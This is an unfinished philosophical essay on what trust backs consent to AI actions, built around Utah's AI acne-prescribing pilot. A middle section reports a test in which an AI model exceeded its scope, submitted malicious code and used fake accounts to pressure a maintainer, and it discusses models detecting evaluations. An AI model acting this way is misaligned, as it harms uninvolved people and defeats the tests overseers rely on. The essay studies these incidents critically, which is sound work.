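# Whose trustworthiness backs consent to an AI's action: the system, the developer or the regulator

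## Consenting to an AI's action without understanding it

By consenting, a person permits something that would otherwise wrong her. A surgeon who operates without consent, for example, commits assault. People now permit artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read their mail, spend their money and choose their medicines, though most cannot judge how a system reaches its decisions or what will follow from them. They consent based on trust instead. Doctors and philosophers argued over this kind of consent well before AI, since patients have rarely understood their treatment in any depth. AI complicates the matter because people can place their trust in the system itself, the company that trained it, or the regulators and auditors who oversee both.

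### The Utah prescribing pilot

A program that began in Utah in October 2026 is a small and fairly low-risk example of the problem. An AI system issues first prescriptions for acne medicine to people who have not visited a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a service that starts at $4.99 a month and passes through three stages of physician review. Nolla Health, a New York company, offers it to adults in Utah through its Nolla Derm app. According to a company post that ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes, the patient verifies her identity, gives informed consent, fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles. Ten or fifteen minutes later she has a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

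In between, the software analyzes the acne and excess oil on her skin and produces an "acne severity score", according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026). Severe or complex cases go to a human doctor. For the rest, the system can choose only from preapproved courses of topical treatment, which are applied to the skin rather than taken as pills, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

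By agreeing, the patient lets Nolla collect pictures of her face and her medical history, and lets software diagnose her skin and choose a drug, as a clinician otherwise would. She can understand much of this. If she reads the screens, she knows that she is dealing with software and that the aim is to clear up her acne. But she cannot judge whether the severity score is right, whether a dermatologist would have noticed something the scan missed, or how often the system is wrong about skin like hers. More figures would not help her much. Nolla reports that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. To use that number, she would need to know who the remaining patients were, and whether the clinicians objected to the strength of a cream or to a mistaken diagnosis.

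Physician review loosens as the pilot goes on. ASCO AI in Oncology describes three stages. In the first, which covers 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. In the third, a physician checks only a weekly sample. The company's own post, as quoted by ABC News, instead says that two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage, and that in the last a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a human. According to the post, moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

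So the fiftieth, three-hundredth and seven-hundredth patients may all tap the same button but consent to different things. A doctor checks the software's recommendation before the fiftieth patient uses the treatment. The three-hundredth patient may already be using the cream when a doctor finds a mistake. If physicians kept disagreeing with 4% of recommendations, this would happen to about 20 of the 500 people in the second stage. The seven-hundredth patient has a 90% chance, on the company's figures, that no doctor will look at her case unless something goes wrong with it.

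The system in this example is the AI inside Nolla Derm. The developer is Nolla Health, the trade name of Magic Health, Inc. and a subsidiary. "Developer" here means the company that trained the system. It may differ from the deployer, the company that offers the system to the public, but press coverage treats Nolla as both. The overseers are public regulators and external auditors. In Utah, the regulators are chiefly the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, and the Division of Professional Licensing. Both signed the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the company. The agreement also provides for outside auditors whom the office has vetted.

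The reviewing physicians are harder to place in this scheme. One of them, Zaid Fadul, is also Nolla's chief medical advisor. A check by the company's own medical team, however conscientious, belongs more with the developer's safeguards than with outside oversight. A patient who reads "physician-reviewed" could easily assume the reviewers are independent.

### Consent, trust and warrant

Consent is valid when it releases someone from a duty. "Authorization" here means the same as consent when the permission concerns an AI system. In this case, the consent-giver is the patient. The consent-receiver, the party released, is Nolla Health, perhaps together with the physician under whose license the prescription is issued. A person who is delirious or being threatened can say "I agree" without releasing anyone, and most writers on medical ethics hold that a person who does not understand what she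 is agreeing to is in a similar position.

The patient's consent is separate from the state's permission. Utah granted Nolla what its law calls regulatory mitigation, which means it set aside or relaxed a licensing rule for the company for a limited time. Only the patient can release Nolla from what it owes her. Even when she agrees to the treatment, she does not agree to bear the harm if it is careless. The Utah Office of AI Policy's terms bar Nolla from using its user agreements to disclaim legal liability for physical or medical harm that results from the system's outputs.

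Another limit on her power is that a person can waive only her own rights. This matters more for AI systems that act in the world than for acne cream. If she scans her roommate's face instead of her own, her tap on the screen doesn't release Nolla from its duties to the roommate. Someone who lets an AI assistant into her mailbox can give up her own privacy, but not the privacy of the people who wrote to her.

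The patient takes on trust most of what she cannot judge. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trust from mere reliance by what happens when each fails. Kant's neighbors are said to have set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will perform. Trust adds the belief that someone owes you that performance, so failure can be a betrayal. The patient merely relies on her phone's camera, but if Nolla hid bad results from her, she would have reason to feel betrayed, and that reaction shows that she had trusted the company. It is harder to say whether anyone can trust the software in this sense or only rely on it.

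Trustworthiness is whatever makes trust well placed, such as competence, honesty and concern for the people who depend on the trusted party. A company can be trustworthy even if no customer trusts it. A patient's trust is warranted when she has good grounds for it, not just a comfortable feeling about the app, and misplaced when the thing she trusts is not trustworthy. Trust can be warranted but misplaced, as when a patient has studied published results that the company forged. It can also be unwarranted but well placed, as when she trusts a trustworthy app only because she likes the color of its logo.

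### Whether trust can do the work of understanding

Many people who join medical trials make little use of the information sheet. They join because they trust the researcher, or the research enterprise as a whole. In *Is Consent Based on Trust Morally Inferior to Consent Based on Information?* (2017), Kongsholm and Kappel considered whether trust-based consent is worse than information-based consent at protecting the values that valid consent is supposed to protect, namely autonomy, voluntariness, non-manipulation and non-exploitation. They concluded that it is not worse for any of them.

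The test can also be applied to the Utah patient, who deals with an app rather than a nurse she has known for years. She exercises her autonomy by choosing whom to leave the decision to, although autonomy looks most at risk when someone else decides. A woman who hires an accountant likewise keeps control of her finances without learning the tax code, and signing forty pages of it unread would give her no more control. Whether the patient's consent is voluntary depends on what happens if she refuses. ASCO AI in Oncology reports, in describing Nolla's aims, that about one American in three lives in a health-care desert. A patient there may feel that the app is her only option, and reading every document the company has would not change that.

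The argument is less secure on manipulation and exploitation. A company can mislead patients with true facts by choosing and ordering them carefully, so information doesn't guarantee protection against manipulation. Still, trust is easier to manufacture than understanding, and a doctor's face on the home screen can do much to win a patient's trust. Exploitation depends on what the company takes from the patient and what it gives her, and an informed patient can sometimes spot a bad bargain that a trusting one would miss. Kongsholm and Kappel's conclusion seems right for a research hospital, where ethics committees and professional habits restrain the people whom patients trust. It applies to an app only if something restrains the app's maker to a similar degree.

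Pär Segerdahl, a philosopher who writes on research ethics, objected to treating information and trust as rival forms of consent, arguing that they are two dimensions of it (Segerdahl, 2017). He pointed to a proposal for biobanks, which store tissue for research that nobody has yet planned. A biobank cannot tell donors which projects will use their samples, but it can explain why, describe the kind of research it supports, and tell them how they may limit the use of what they give. This model transfers rather well to AI. Nolla cannot tell a patient in advance what the system will conclude about her face, but it can tell her which treatments the system may choose from and when a human takes over.

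Martin's *Trustworthiness as information* (2023) makes a bolder argument in reply to the philosopher Tom Dougherty. Dougherty held that valid consent requires both descriptive information (roughly, facts about the act) and contextual information (roughly, facts about its circumstances). Martin answers that either can be enough alone to release someone from a duty. Delegation, like consent, changes what other people may do, yet people often delegate on trust, with neither kind of information. A man who gives his sister power of attorney before an operation knows her, but not what she will sign or in what circumstances. If that is enough for delegation, Martin argues, then a person's trustworthiness is itself a kind of information, and it can satisfy the understanding condition for consent just as the other kinds do.

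One weakness in the analogy is that a delegate normally takes on a duty to act for the person who appointed her, while consent alone creates no such duty. The sister who sells the house to herself has broken that duty. A patient who consents on trust may therefore have less protection than the man who gave his sister power of attorney. Perhaps the most useful implication of Martin's conclusion is that, if trustworthiness is information, a person can be misinformed about it. A patient who wrongly believes that Nolla is trustworthy would be in much the same position as one who wrongly believes that a cream has no side effects.

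An older, opposing view holds that nobody can consent to what she does not understand. In their classic *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp describe informed consent as an autonomous authorization that requires substantial understanding of what one authorizes. On this view, consent is always to a particular act, so a person who knows neither the act's purpose nor its risks has not identified anything to permit and has merely stopped objecting. Explanation also has practical benefits. Patients who depend on a clinic and like its staff may pay less attention to risks, so explaining the risks is especially important in those relationships. A duty to explain also disciplines the person explaining, since a plan that sounds bad when described aloud may well be bad. If trust could replace explanation, parties with more to hide would have a stronger incentive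 to win trust through charm.

This objection succeeds against blind trust, but the Utah patient knows the purpose and can know the general kind of risk involved in putting a medicated cream on her face. She cannot assess how likely the system is to choose badly, but trust seems a fair substitute for that assessment, as it is when a passenger boards an aircraft. Trust is no substitute for knowing what kind of act she permits. If Nolla used her face scans to build a product for identifying people in crowds, her trust in its acne treatment would not have authorized that. The most defensible position is therefore that the person consenting must understand what sort of thing will happen and why, but may rely on trust for how well and how safely it will go.

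### How a layperson can have grounds for trust

Trust can stand in for understanding only if it is warranted, and it is not obvious how someone who knows neither dermatology nor computer science could have warranted trust. John Hardwig gave the basic answer in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). A layperson who cannot follow an expert's reasons may still have good reasons to believe that the expert has them. Hardwig held that deferring is often more rational than thinking for oneself, because one's own inquiry would be worse. Experts also depend on one another. He described a physics experiment whose published report had 99 authors, none of whom could have done or fully checked the work alone.

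That raises the question of how a layperson can tell a good expert from a bad one. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman imagined a novice facing two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The Utah patient has no second expert in front of her, but she can use the same list.

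A track record is most directly evidence about the system. Goldman thought it might be the novice's best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. For example, a novice who cannot calculate when an eclipse will occur can still see whether it happens on the predicted day. For Nolla's system, the record consists of the 96% figure and whatever the pilot adds to it. How much such a record proves depends on which cases it covers and who counted them. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the state verifies the key figures in companies' reports.

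She can judge the developer partly by its interests. Nolla earns money from subscriptions and will presumably spend less on physicians' time once the pilot reaches its last stage, so it has a motive to interpret its own results favorably. Other arrangements counter such motives. The company must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or else insure itself, it is not allowed to sell patients' data, and the Utah Office of AI Policy says that it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by sending fewer cases to a human. A patient can weigh these facts without medical knowledge, because they concern what people want and what they would lose by cheating, which most adults have some practice at judging.

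A credential depends on whoever issues it, and here the evidence from overseers is thinner than a patient might suppose. The familiar credential in medicine is a license. When Utah let an earlier AI system renew prescriptions, Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, whom Sunil quotes, said that the state had in effect given a medical license to something that is not human. The state denies that its agreements license AI companies to practice. The license behind each prescription belongs to a human physician. *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*, the Utah Office of AI Policy's guide to the program of supervised tests that includes the pilot, adds that acceptance is not an endorsement or approval and that the state is not responsible for what a participant does. Instead of a credential, the patient has the knowledge that independent clinicians and a working group of the state's Medical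 Licensing Board looked at the proposal, and that the office audits the company and can end the pilot at any time. She could also find out that the Medical Board has raised concerns with the office about how it supervises the prescribing pilots.

Goldman's other two kinds of evidence, agreement among experts and the arguments they give, do not belong to any one party. Agreement counts only to the extent that the experts judge independently, and a physician who sees the system's recommendation before forming a view may be repeating it. A novice mostly cannot assess the arguments, although Goldman allowed that she can notice how well each side answers objections. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology's report whether Nolla's software is a medical device and, if so, whether the federal Food and Drug Administration had cleared it before the pilot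 began. Utah's office says that its pilots do not interfere with the agency's authority, which does not answer Gerke's question. A patient who follows that exchange learns something about the people she is asked to trust, even though it does not teach her anything about acne.

Few patients will follow it. Most will see a price, a consent screen and a camera, and will vaguely believe that somebody must have checked. That belief has some value, because in Utah somebody did. A patient's warrant may rest on the system, the developer or the overseers, but she can't assess all three equally well. She sees the system's record only because Nolla reports it, and she has reason to believe Nolla's report partly because the state audits it. One could conclude that her trust really rests on the overseers. One could also say that it rests on the system, because the system's choice is what touches her skin,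 and the company and the state are only her evidence that the choice is a good one. Or one could say that it rests on the company, which asked for her consent and is the party that her consent releases. Each answer picks out a different thing that must actually be trustworthy before her tap on the screen releases anyone.

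## The view that the system's own reliability backs consent

Suppose two companies offer identical acne software, but one company is honest and the other forged its medical references. Both copies read a patient's photographs in the same way and choose the same cream, which will clear or burn her skin regardless of which company she signed up with. The case for resting consent on the system itself starts from the fact that the system performs the action the patient permits. Whether she was wise to permit it therefore depends on the system's dispositions, meaning what it would do across the range of cases it might meet, and not on who built it.

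This argument is stronger for AI than for most products. An engineer who designs a bridge can usually calculate how much weight it will hold, so a driver can infer a good deal about the bridge from her skill and honesty. Developers train AI systems on data instead of writing out their behavior, and they discover much of that behavior only by testing. A careless company can therefore release a reliable system, and a careful one can release a system with a serious fault that someone who asks only about the company may miss.

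A difficulty with this view is that a patient cannot inspect a system's dispositions, and engineers who examine its internals find millions of numbers that mean little individually.

### Reliability without a look inside

Scientists faced this problem before AI developers did, because they had long relied on computer simulations with too many steps for a person to check. Philosophers call such processes epistemically opaque. Weather forecasts depend on these simulations, so nobody could responsibly believe a forecast if that required following every step behind it.

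*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) proposes a position called computational reliabilism, based on Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrated reliability with an espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but the owner of a reliable one can expect another good cup tomorrow. Durán and Formanek apply the theory to simulations, arguing that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, even though she cannot follow it.

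In the plain form of Goldman's theory, the process has to be reliable, but the believer needs no reason to think that it is. A patient who tapped "agree" on a whim would meet this standard if the system happened to be reliable. Her trust would be well placed, though few people would call it warranted. Durán and Formanek therefore restored a requirement that Goldman had dropped. Researchers must give reasons for relying on the methods they used to judge the computation reliable, though they need not justify each of its steps.

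Durán and Formanek discuss four sources of such reasons. The first is verification, which establishes that the program correctly solves the equations behind it, together with validation, which compares its output with measurements of the real world. The second is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several differently structured models and check whether their results agree. One team simulated an influenza-like epidemic in Italy with two such models. The predicted timing of the peak was very similar in both, but the estimates of how much of the population would be affected differed by 5% to 10%, so the timing deserved more confidence than the size. The remaining sources are the history of similar techniques, including their failures, and expert judgment, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak by itself.

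Any of these can fail. A simulation that needs random starting points will give the researcher misleading results if the points her program supplies aren't really random, however well everything else works. Her trust in the result depends on a chain of reliable processes, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, restated the position for AI and sorted the evidence into three kinds of "reliability indicator". The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, error rates and data handling. The second is scientific practice, or whether the system draws on sound theory. The third is social, or whether other people have tested, disputed and eventually accepted the system's output. For example, researchers used a drug-discovery system called BenevolentAI to pick out the arthritis drug baricitinib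 as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the first team then advised caution for those patients. Durán and Pozzi treat such disputes as part of what justifies belief in the output.

Accuracy alone is not enough, as an example in Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) shows. Two computer scientists trained a neural network to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals, with roughly 95% accuracy. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original labels were correlated with some real pattern in the photographs. But crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and no accepted theory connects it with the curve of a person's mouth. Durán concludes that the network's results do not justify believing that a particular person is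 a criminal. The Utah system's 96% agreement with clinicians has firmer support because dermatology connects the appearance of a patient's skin with the treatments that help it.

Durán and Pozzi also describe two weaknesses in the position. A system that is nearly always right counts as reliable even if its one mistake is to tell a patient with cancer that she is healthy. And where only a few indicators are available, those few have too much influence on the verdict, which they call the "tyranny of the few". The first weakness seems more serious for consent, because a patient permits something to happen to her and not to the average patient. How reliable a system must be depends on what she is letting it do. She can reasonably accept a 1% chance of a poor choice when the worst outcome is a rash, but perhaps not when it is a missed tumor.

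### Obligations for software

Even clocks and espresso machines can be reliable, but trust in Baier's sense requires that someone have an obligation to perform. Some philosophers deny that a machine can have obligations to anyone. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) argued that software can be trustworthy, not just reliable, without having a mind.

They first define trustworthiness in general as a disposition to fulfill one's obligations. A trustworthy babysitter, for example, is strongly disposed to do what babysitters ought to do. The definition does not depend on her motives, so it does not exclude things that have no motives.

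Simion and Kelp then need obligations that software could have, and they find them in functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood, so there is a way it ought to work, even though it cannot make promises. An artifact gets its design function from its designer's intentions. It gets what Simion and Kelp call its etiological function from a history of success, which helps explain why things of its kind still exist. People keep making knives, for example, because knives have cut well and people have benefited. The two functions usually coincide, but when they conflict, the etiological one takes priority.

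For example, suppose a cancer-diagnosis system's design leaves it unable to recognize the simplest and most common tumors. It works as its designer planned, yet it is less trustworthy than a system that can recognize them. Simion and Kelp's explanation is that diagnostic systems continue to exist partly because they recognize tumors, so this one ought to recognize them too, whatever its designer intended.

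The stronger a system's disposition to meet its obligations, the more trustworthy it is, and it counts as trustworthy outright when that disposition is strong enough for the purpose at hand. The context determines which tasks matter and how dependably the system must perform them. For acne software, the tasks presumably include choosing a suitable cream and sending severe cases to a doctor, but they may not include explaining its decisions. Simion and Kelp think that a credit-scoring system probably ought to give explanations, because a rejected applicant needs to know how to improve her score. They don't ask as much of a diagnostic system, since most patients would understand little of its explanations. That fits well with the idea that trust can substitute for some of a patient's understanding.

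The philosopher Dong-yong Choi objected that having a function does not oblige a thing to fulfill it. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, replied that the obligation is conditional. A navigation device ought to guide people only when it is functioning normally in normal conditions, so a device that is never installed in a car breaches no obligation. This answers Choi, but it also means that if the patient's unusual skin falls outside normal conditions, the system can fail her without breaching any obligation. She has no way of telling where normal conditions end.

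Choi also argued that someone disposed to do more than duty requires is more trustworthy than someone who does only what is required. Kelp and Simion imagined two nurseries with identical records, one of which gives the children a sticker at the end of each week. Parents may prefer that nursery, but it is no more trustworthy than the other. This seems right for consent, because a patient needs the system to do what she agreed to and doesn't need it to do more.

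### How much a clean record proves

Both accounts rest on a disposition, which nobody can observe directly. Durán says reliability is a propensity, not merely a track record. The record is evidence of the propensity, and a simple calculation shows roughly how strong that evidence is.

Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in each case, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through n cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a clean record counts as surprising when it had less than a 5% chance, the largest p that would leave it unsurprising satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

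After 100 prescriptions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. After 500, it is about 0.6%. The true rate may be much lower, but a system with a 3% failure rate would still have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of completing its first 100 prescriptions without a failure. A single failure among the first 100 raises the bound to about 4.7%. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, the system would need 30,000 prescriptions without a failure.

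A failure rate of 0.6% might be good enough for acne cream, depending on what counts as a failure. A hundred approvals in the first stage of the Utah pilot would be evidence that physicians agree with the software, but a bad reaction to the cream might take weeks to appear. The calculation also pools patients who may differ. If only 20 of the 500 had very dark skin, zero failures among them would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 14% in that group.

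A clean record is even weaker evidence of reliability when later patients differ from earlier ones. Suppose a system fails in 0.2% of ordinary cases and 10% of cases of a rarer kind, which at first make up 1% of patients. The overall failure rate is about 0.3%, and the system has more than a one-in-five chance of treating 500 patients without a failure. Then the company advertises more widely, and the rarer kind grows to 20% of patients. Although the software hasn't changed, the failure rate rises to about 2.2%, more than three times the upper bound that the clean record seemed to set.

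Durán's real example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which produced diagnoses and treatment plans for cancer patients. It succeeded in the United States, although he notes reports that many of the claims for it were inflated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. Durán would call the system "locally" reliable. An update, like a change of patients, can make a system's past record a poor guide to its reliability, because the record then describes software no longer in use.

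### When a system can tell that it is being tested

The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in a test as in any other case. That is probably a safe assumption for software that grades photographs and picks from a short list, but less so for general-purpose AI agents, because they can sometimes detect that someone may be testing them.

A test in July 2026 showed how badly relying on a system's own reliability can go wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its usual practice then, and the cyber safeguards built into Anthropic's general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs,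 the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

The institute's researchers then replayed the test in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. UK AISI reported that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The problem was most prominent in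 Mythos 5, but other companies' models gave similar results.

The gap between the model's answers and its actions matters for consent because a person might sensibly question an AI assistant before giving it access to her mail, as she would interview a human one. The replays suggest that if the assistant told her it would never write to strangers in her name, she would learn rather little about what it will do.

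Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, and their output more often included statements that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognizing the test. Both explanations predict good behavior in a test but differ on behavior outside one, so repeating the same test would not show which is right.

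Evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it is being tested, appears to be growing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document released with the model in November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew when it was under evaluation, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous forum writer cheema (2026) examined the equivalent document for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found internal signs that the model took the situation for a test in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It also connected those signs with a particular choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimated how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, evaluators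 can't correct the audit's results for the effect.

For systems like these, n clean tests put an upper bound on the failure rate in tests, but that bound applies to ordinary use only if the system behaves the same way in both. A failed test is less vulnerable to this problem, so it can be more informative to a user than a passed one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model had reasoned that its situation was not real, since its reasons for thinking so may be worthless.

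### Reliable at what, and for whom

A system can reliably do something its user never wanted. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, turned this into a dilemma by separating representational functions, which consist in getting the facts right, from other functions. A tumor detector has a representational function, but YouTube's recommender system, which YouTube optimized to keep people watching, does not. Researchers have linked the recommender to the spread of conspiracy videos. If functions of every kind create the obligations that determine trustworthiness, Simion and Kelp must call the recommender maximally trustworthy so long as people keep watching. If only representational functions count, the recommender is rightly excluded, but so is AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system that writes useful code and seems a good candidate for trust.

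The philosopher Rune Nyrup pressed the first half of this dilemma, arguing that a system's function may work against its users' interests. The owner of an acne app, for example, might tune it to pick creams that help without quite curing, so that patients keep subscribing. The app would perform this function very well and stay in business because it did, so its etiological function would protect patients no better than its design. Nyrup proposed to derive a system's obligations instead from the norms that should govern the social practice it takes part in, in this case medicine.

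Kelp and Simion accept the result that Carter thought absurd. They say the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, because that is not one of its functions. They compare it to a gangster who promptly carries out a killing his boss ordered. What he does is abhorrent, but it still counts toward his being a trustworthy gang member. In their view, moral norms bear on whether and how people should use the recommender, but not on how trustworthy it is. In response to Nyrup's proposal, they point out that machines have taken over human roles in factories without becoming subject to moral norms.

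Kelp and Simion's account may well be right about the word "trustworthy", but it leaves out most of what the patient needs for consent. The gangster is trustworthy to his boss, but that gives his victims no reason to let him in. The patient wants to know whether the system will dependably do what she has agreed to, and a system can be trustworthy in this sense without doing that.

Someone who wants consent to rest on the system can give a better reply by taking the standard from the consent itself. The patient permits the software to choose a treatment that suits her skin, so her trust is well placed if the software is strongly disposed to do that. The app that half cures her fails this standard, whatever its function. On this version, it makes no difference in principle who set the function, and the identical copies run by the honest and the dishonest company are equally trustworthy.

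Knowing what the company was aiming at makes a good deal of difference in practice, because a function that works against patients and one that works for them lead to the same choice in most cases. An app tuned for subscriptions and an app tuned for cures might both prescribe a mild cream for mild acne, and 500 clean prescriptions might not tell them apart. Their choices would differ where a cure costs the company money. A patient who knows the company's aim knows where to expect trouble, while the record can show her only after the trouble has happened to somebody. The company can also change the function overnight, so predicting next month's prescription partly means predicting what the company will do.

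Whoever reports the record is even harder to leave out. The rule of three takes the number of failures as given, but someone has to find them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search through about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. Anthropic used an AI agent to speed up the search and reported three incidents in July. The search had missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic noticed in August while gathering material to share with METR, an outside evaluator. The batch contained a fourth incident. A much wider search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious. The count rose even though the models' past behavior had not changed, because people had looked harder, and they might not have done so without an outsider waiting for the files.

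The same applies to smaller systems. If reviewers catch only half of a system's failures, a system with a clean record of 500 cases can still have a failure rate of up to 1.2%, instead of 0.6%. If they review only one case in ten, as Nolla's company post describes for the last stage of the Utah pilot, they check only 50 of 500 prescriptions, and the upper bound is about 6%.

The system's dispositions can determine whether the patient's trust is well placed, at least as far as the treatment goes, but they cannot give her grounds for that trust. Her grounds come from what other people tell her about the function and the record, so they are only as good as those people's honesty and diligence. The exception is a person who can check the results herself. Someone who has checked all ten emails an assistant sorted each day for two years, and found no errors, has 7,300 cases of the kind she cares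 about. She can put the failure rate below about 0.04% without relying on anyone else's word, provided that nobody has changed the software in the meantime. Few people have such a record when they first consent.

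## The view that the developer's trustworthiness backs consent

A patient without years of her own results depends on what Nolla tells her about its software. Some philosophers go further and argue that she can trust Nolla but can only rely on the software, because software owes her nothing. On this view, if her consent rests on trust, it rests on trust in the people who made the software.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

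*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) makes this argument against a European Commission expert group, which had proposed that people should trust AI technology itself as well as the organizations behind it. Ryan grants that AI meets many of the requirements for trust. A passenger in a self-driving car can be confident that it will get her home, believe that it is competent to do so, and be vulnerable if it fails. The same is true of an elevator, but people don't feel betrayed when one breaks down.

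Some philosophers say that trust, unlike mere reliance, requires goodwill. A trusted friend is moved by the thought that someone is counting on her, but AI has no feelings, so nothing can move it. Others say that trust requires answerability, because a trusted person accepts an obligation and takes the blame if she doesn't meet it. Ryan argues that AI cannot take blame either, and that pretending it can would let its makers escape theirs. AI does fit a third account, which treats trust as a prediction from past behavior, but Ryan replies that this is only reliance. In an example he borrows from Nancy Potter, a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions, so they can rely on him without trusting him.

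Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, reaches the same conclusion by asking what trust is for. A friend has an extra reason to keep your secret if she knows you are counting on her, so trusting her makes her a little more likely to keep it. In his own summary, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Al points out that trusting a car does not make it less likely to break down, and that YouTube does not recommend better videos to people who trust it. Blame can likewise change how a developer behaves, but it does not directly change the route that Google Maps picks.

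Both arguments concern narrow AI, meaning software built for a limited task, and Nolla's system fits that description well. They are weaker for general-purpose agents. What a language model does depends partly on what its user writes, and a developer could train it to take more care when the user writes that she is counting on it. That might be enough for Al, though not for those who require felt goodwill. Present systems may not do even this, since Claude Mythos 5 did not attack less when told that its target was a real person.

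Institutions are a harder case for the argument, because a company has no feelings either. If trust required feelings, the patient could trust Nolla's staff but not Nolla. Al answers that an institution can respond to trust through its people, and that a hospital whose staff were indifferent to patients' trust would not be trustworthy even if its care were perfect. Ryan notes that philosophers disagree about whether trust in an organization is really trust in its members, but thinks his argument holds either way. Buyers on eBay, for example, rely on its algorithms but trust the company to deal with swindlers.

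Al's answer leaves it unclear why, if staff can make a hospital responsive, engineers who retrain a system after complaints don't make the system responsive too. The best reply is probably that staff are part of a hospital, but engineers are not part of the software. Nolla as a whole responds to the patient's complaint, and the software is one of its parts. The patient's trust in Nolla is then like a passenger's trust in an airline that uses an autopilot.

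Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the view that trust in technology is trust in people. The strong version denies that technology is ever the real object of trust. The weak version accepts that technology can be a real object of trust, but holds that, on closer inspection, people and institutions are too. Freiman also reports an argument by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson that people hold institutions to account even though institutions are also complex and autonomous. For example, carmakers answer for accidents involving their autonomous cars. Bryson argues that nobody needs to trust the machine if investigators can trace a failure to people.

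Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, finds such arguments against trust in machines inconclusive. He discusses C. Thi Nguyen's proposal that to trust something is to rely on it without questioning whether it will do what is needed. In that sense, people can trust ropes and phones, and a patient who has stopped reading her treatment plans trusts the app. Viehoff also objects that anyone who reserves trust for agents gives up the ability to *distrust* machines, and distrusting the app may be what a sensible patient should do.

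Much of this dispute is about which concept of trust is most useful, and consent depends less on the answer than one might expect. A patient can have good grounds for relying on software even if she cannot trust it, so the system's reliability still matters if Ryan is right. The argument's force comes from Nolla's duties to take care and to tell the truth about risks, which continue after the patient's tap and which an acne classifier could not have. The patient needs Nolla to fulfil those duties, whether or not her attitude to the software counts as trust.

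### What makes a company trustworthy

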